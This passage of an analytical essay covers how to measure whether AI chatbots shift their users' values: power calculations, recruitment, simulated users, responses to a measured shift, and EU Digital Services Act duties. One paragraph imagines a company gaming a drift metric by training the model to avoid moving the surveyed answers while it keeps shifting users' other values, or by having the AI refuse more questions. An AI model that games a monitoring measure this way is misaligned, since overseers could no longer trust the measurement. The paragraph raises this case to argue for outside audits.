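The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of this size. With a *d* of 0.02, each arm needs 39,200 people.

Detecting a difference of 0.02 between the effects on two equally large groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, takes four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of 0.02. This is because each average covers only half the people in an arm, and the calculation combines the errors of four averages instead of two. If one group makes up only a tenth of the participants, it takes about 11 times as many.

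The experiment needs far fewer participants if researchers measure people's values beforehand. Someone who already cares a great deal about equality will probably score high afterwards whatever the AI says, and researchers can remove that predictable part of the variation. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of *r*, the number of participants needed falls to (1 − *r*²) times what it would be without the earlier measurement.

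| Correlation between earlier and later scores | People per arm, effect of 0.02 | People per arm, difference of 0.02 between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier measurement | 39,200 | 156,800 |
| 0.5 | 29,400 | 117,600 |
| 0.7 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.9 | 7,400 | 29,800 |

An experiment would need about 29,000 people per arm for the least stable of Rokeach's 18 values, which has a test-retest correlation of 0.51, and about 8,800 per arm for the most stable, which has a correlation of 0.88.

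Weak encouragement also increases the number of people needed. Without an earlier measurement, an experiment that reduced use by 83%, as the Facebook payment did, would need about 57,000 people per arm. If a company offered free subscriptions and only a quarter of the recipients started using the AI because of them, the difference between the arms would be a quarter as large as if all of them had. Each arm would then need 16 times as many people as in that ideal case, or about 627,000.

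Even the Facebook experiment was too small to reliably detect effects of this size. Its margin of error on affective polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations, so it would have detected a true effect of 0.02 only about a quarter of the time.

Recruitment could be the hardest part. Only about one in 530 of the people Meta invited ended up in the main analysis. At that rate, recruiting 78,400 people for two arms would take about 42 million invitations. Without an earlier measurement, comparing two groups would take about 167 million invitations, more than the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. A company that asked people only to answer surveys would probably do better, since the Facebook volunteers also had to be willing to give up their accounts. But volunteers differ from other users whatever they are asked to do. Those in the Facebook experiment were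 more liberal and more interested in civic content, so the researchers had to give some people's answers extra weight.

A company would also want to test many values in many groups, which makes chance findings likely. In the Facebook experiment, leaving the platform appeared to reduce affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations. This result was barely statistically significant on its own, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

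With four groups of values and five groups of users, a company would make 20 comparisons. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% significance threshold by 20. This raises the number of people needed per arm to detect an effect of 0.02 from 39,200 to about 75,000. The company could instead name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the others as leads to test in the next experiment.

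### Cheaper signals

AI companies already have an enormous record of what people type. Anthropic's tool Clio uses AI to summarise conversations and group them by topic, so staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic researchers used AI to catalogue the values Claude expressed in real conversations.

Neither method measures what users value afterwards. Messages about achievement could double because more people were using the chatbot to write job applications. Someone who asks for an essay praising tradition may be a student with an assignment. Such summaries are more useful for deciding what to investigate. For instance, if Claude began to mention personal success more often in career advice, the company could survey people who had asked for that advice.

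A company could also ask users whether the AI had changed their minds. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44% of people who discussed policies with a chatbot said that it had. But people often misjudge how their own views have changed, as the repeat of the death penalty experiment showed, and someone whose priorities have shifted slightly may not notice.

Simulating users would be even cheaper. A company could have an AI play thousands of people, let them talk to a new model, and see whether their values changed. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, give a reason to distrust the results. They created about 1,200 characters from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values. Each character had a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing survival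 and security to valuing self-expression. Three AI models then played the characters in nearly 4,000 conversations on subjects such as pensions and university fees, and another AI judged which values the characters expressed.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters that clearly expressed their assigned values at the start | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Characters whose values later drifted | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
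| Moderate on both scales (19.8% as assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival-focused (10.3% as assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

The last two rows show how common each combination was at the end. Moderates became rarer with every model, while several unusual combinations of values became more common. Since few characters drifted, most of this distortion was there from the beginning. A company that checked only for drift would have concluded that its simulated population was stable and missed the initial distortion.

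The percentages are rough because they depend on an AI's judgment. Two of the three models are also now old. In a small test with 82 characters, removing details such as age, job and religion helped GPT-4o and Gemini, which then clearly expressed the assigned values about 70% of the time. But a company that wants to know how different groups react can't leave out the details that define those groups.

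Short experiments with real people are a better compromise. Hewitt and colleagues suggest using *DeliberationBench* for monitoring, and a company could repeat it for each new model with a few thousand participants. It measures attitudes after one conversation rather than values after a year, so it would serve mainly as an early warning.

Like *DeliberationBench*, any measure of drift could become a target in itself. If managers earned bonuses for keeping drift low, they could make the AI refuse more questions, or survey users only after brief effects had faded. They might also train the model to avoid shifting users' answers to the survey questions while it continued to shift their other values. An outside body could make this harder by choosing the survey dates and keeping some of the questions secret.

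### What to do about a shift

Suppose a company finds that, compared with a web search, its AI has led users to value freedom more relative to equality. Whatever the company does next will also influence users, and leaving the AI unchanged would let the shift continue.

The company should first look for factual errors in the AI's answers. If the AI has been exaggerating how many jobs a wage rise would eliminate, correcting the figure is justified whatever happens to people's values, because the company doesn't have to decide how much anyone should care about equality. The same applies to flaws in how the AI presents true information. If it nearly always puts the employers' case first, the company could randomize the order. If the shift remains after these corrections, it may come from people learning accurate facts or thinking harder about a question, and then it isn't clear that anything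 needs correcting.

Disclosing a shift would let users judge the AI's influence for themselves. But a notice that an AI had moved its users to the left, like the warnings about ChatGPT's politics, might make conservatives discount its accurate answers. A detailed public report would probably reach fewer users than a label on every answer, but it could state the size of the shift, the baseline and the margin of error.

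An outside audit would help most before the company changes anything, because auditors could check whether the shift is real and what caused it. Wagner's criticisms of the Facebook project suggest that auditors would need access to the raw data, some funding from outside the company, and a say in which questions take priority.

The hardest option to defend is counter-steering, in which the company makes the AI emphasise equality until the average returns to where it was. The company would then be choosing what its users should value, which breaks neutrality of aim. It could also shift the values of users whom the original change never affected. If last year's model raised the importance of freedom by 2 points and half of this year's users are new, counter-steering by 2 points would return the old users to where they started but leave the new ones 2 points below their own starting point. If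 the original shift had already faded, counter-steering would push the old users too far as well.

### What companies and regulators do now

The political bias tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have published score the AI's answers and don't measure changes in users. Companies may know more than they publish. Wagner says Meta had done a lot of internal research on questions much like those the academics wanted to study.

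European law now requires at least one AI company to look for its product's effects on society. On 31 August 2026, the EU made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot subject to the strictest rules of its Digital Services Act, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). These rules apply to search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

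OpenAI will have to assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires it to do this at least once a year and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

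None of this explicitly requires a company to measure its users' values. The duty covers only negative effects, so someone would first have to decide that a shift towards freedom or security was bad for civic discourse. Companies assess themselves, and independent auditors check their work. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* notes that the Act gives no general definition of the "systemic risks" companies must look for. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* reviewed how large platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X had reported on elections and civic discourse. It found no substantive progress between the first set of reports and the second, published in November 2025.

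It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The EU classified it as a search engine, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess anyway. If it doesn't, OpenAI might have to examine an answer about the minimum wage that drew on a web search, but not a similar answer the model wrote from its training alone.

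The Act's rules on data access may be more useful. Approved researchers can request company data to study these risks and judge whether the company's remedies work. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could combine such data with responses from their own survey panel, if the participants agreed. But the rules don't let researchers decide which users get which answer, so a randomized test inside ChatGPT would still need OpenAI's cooperation.
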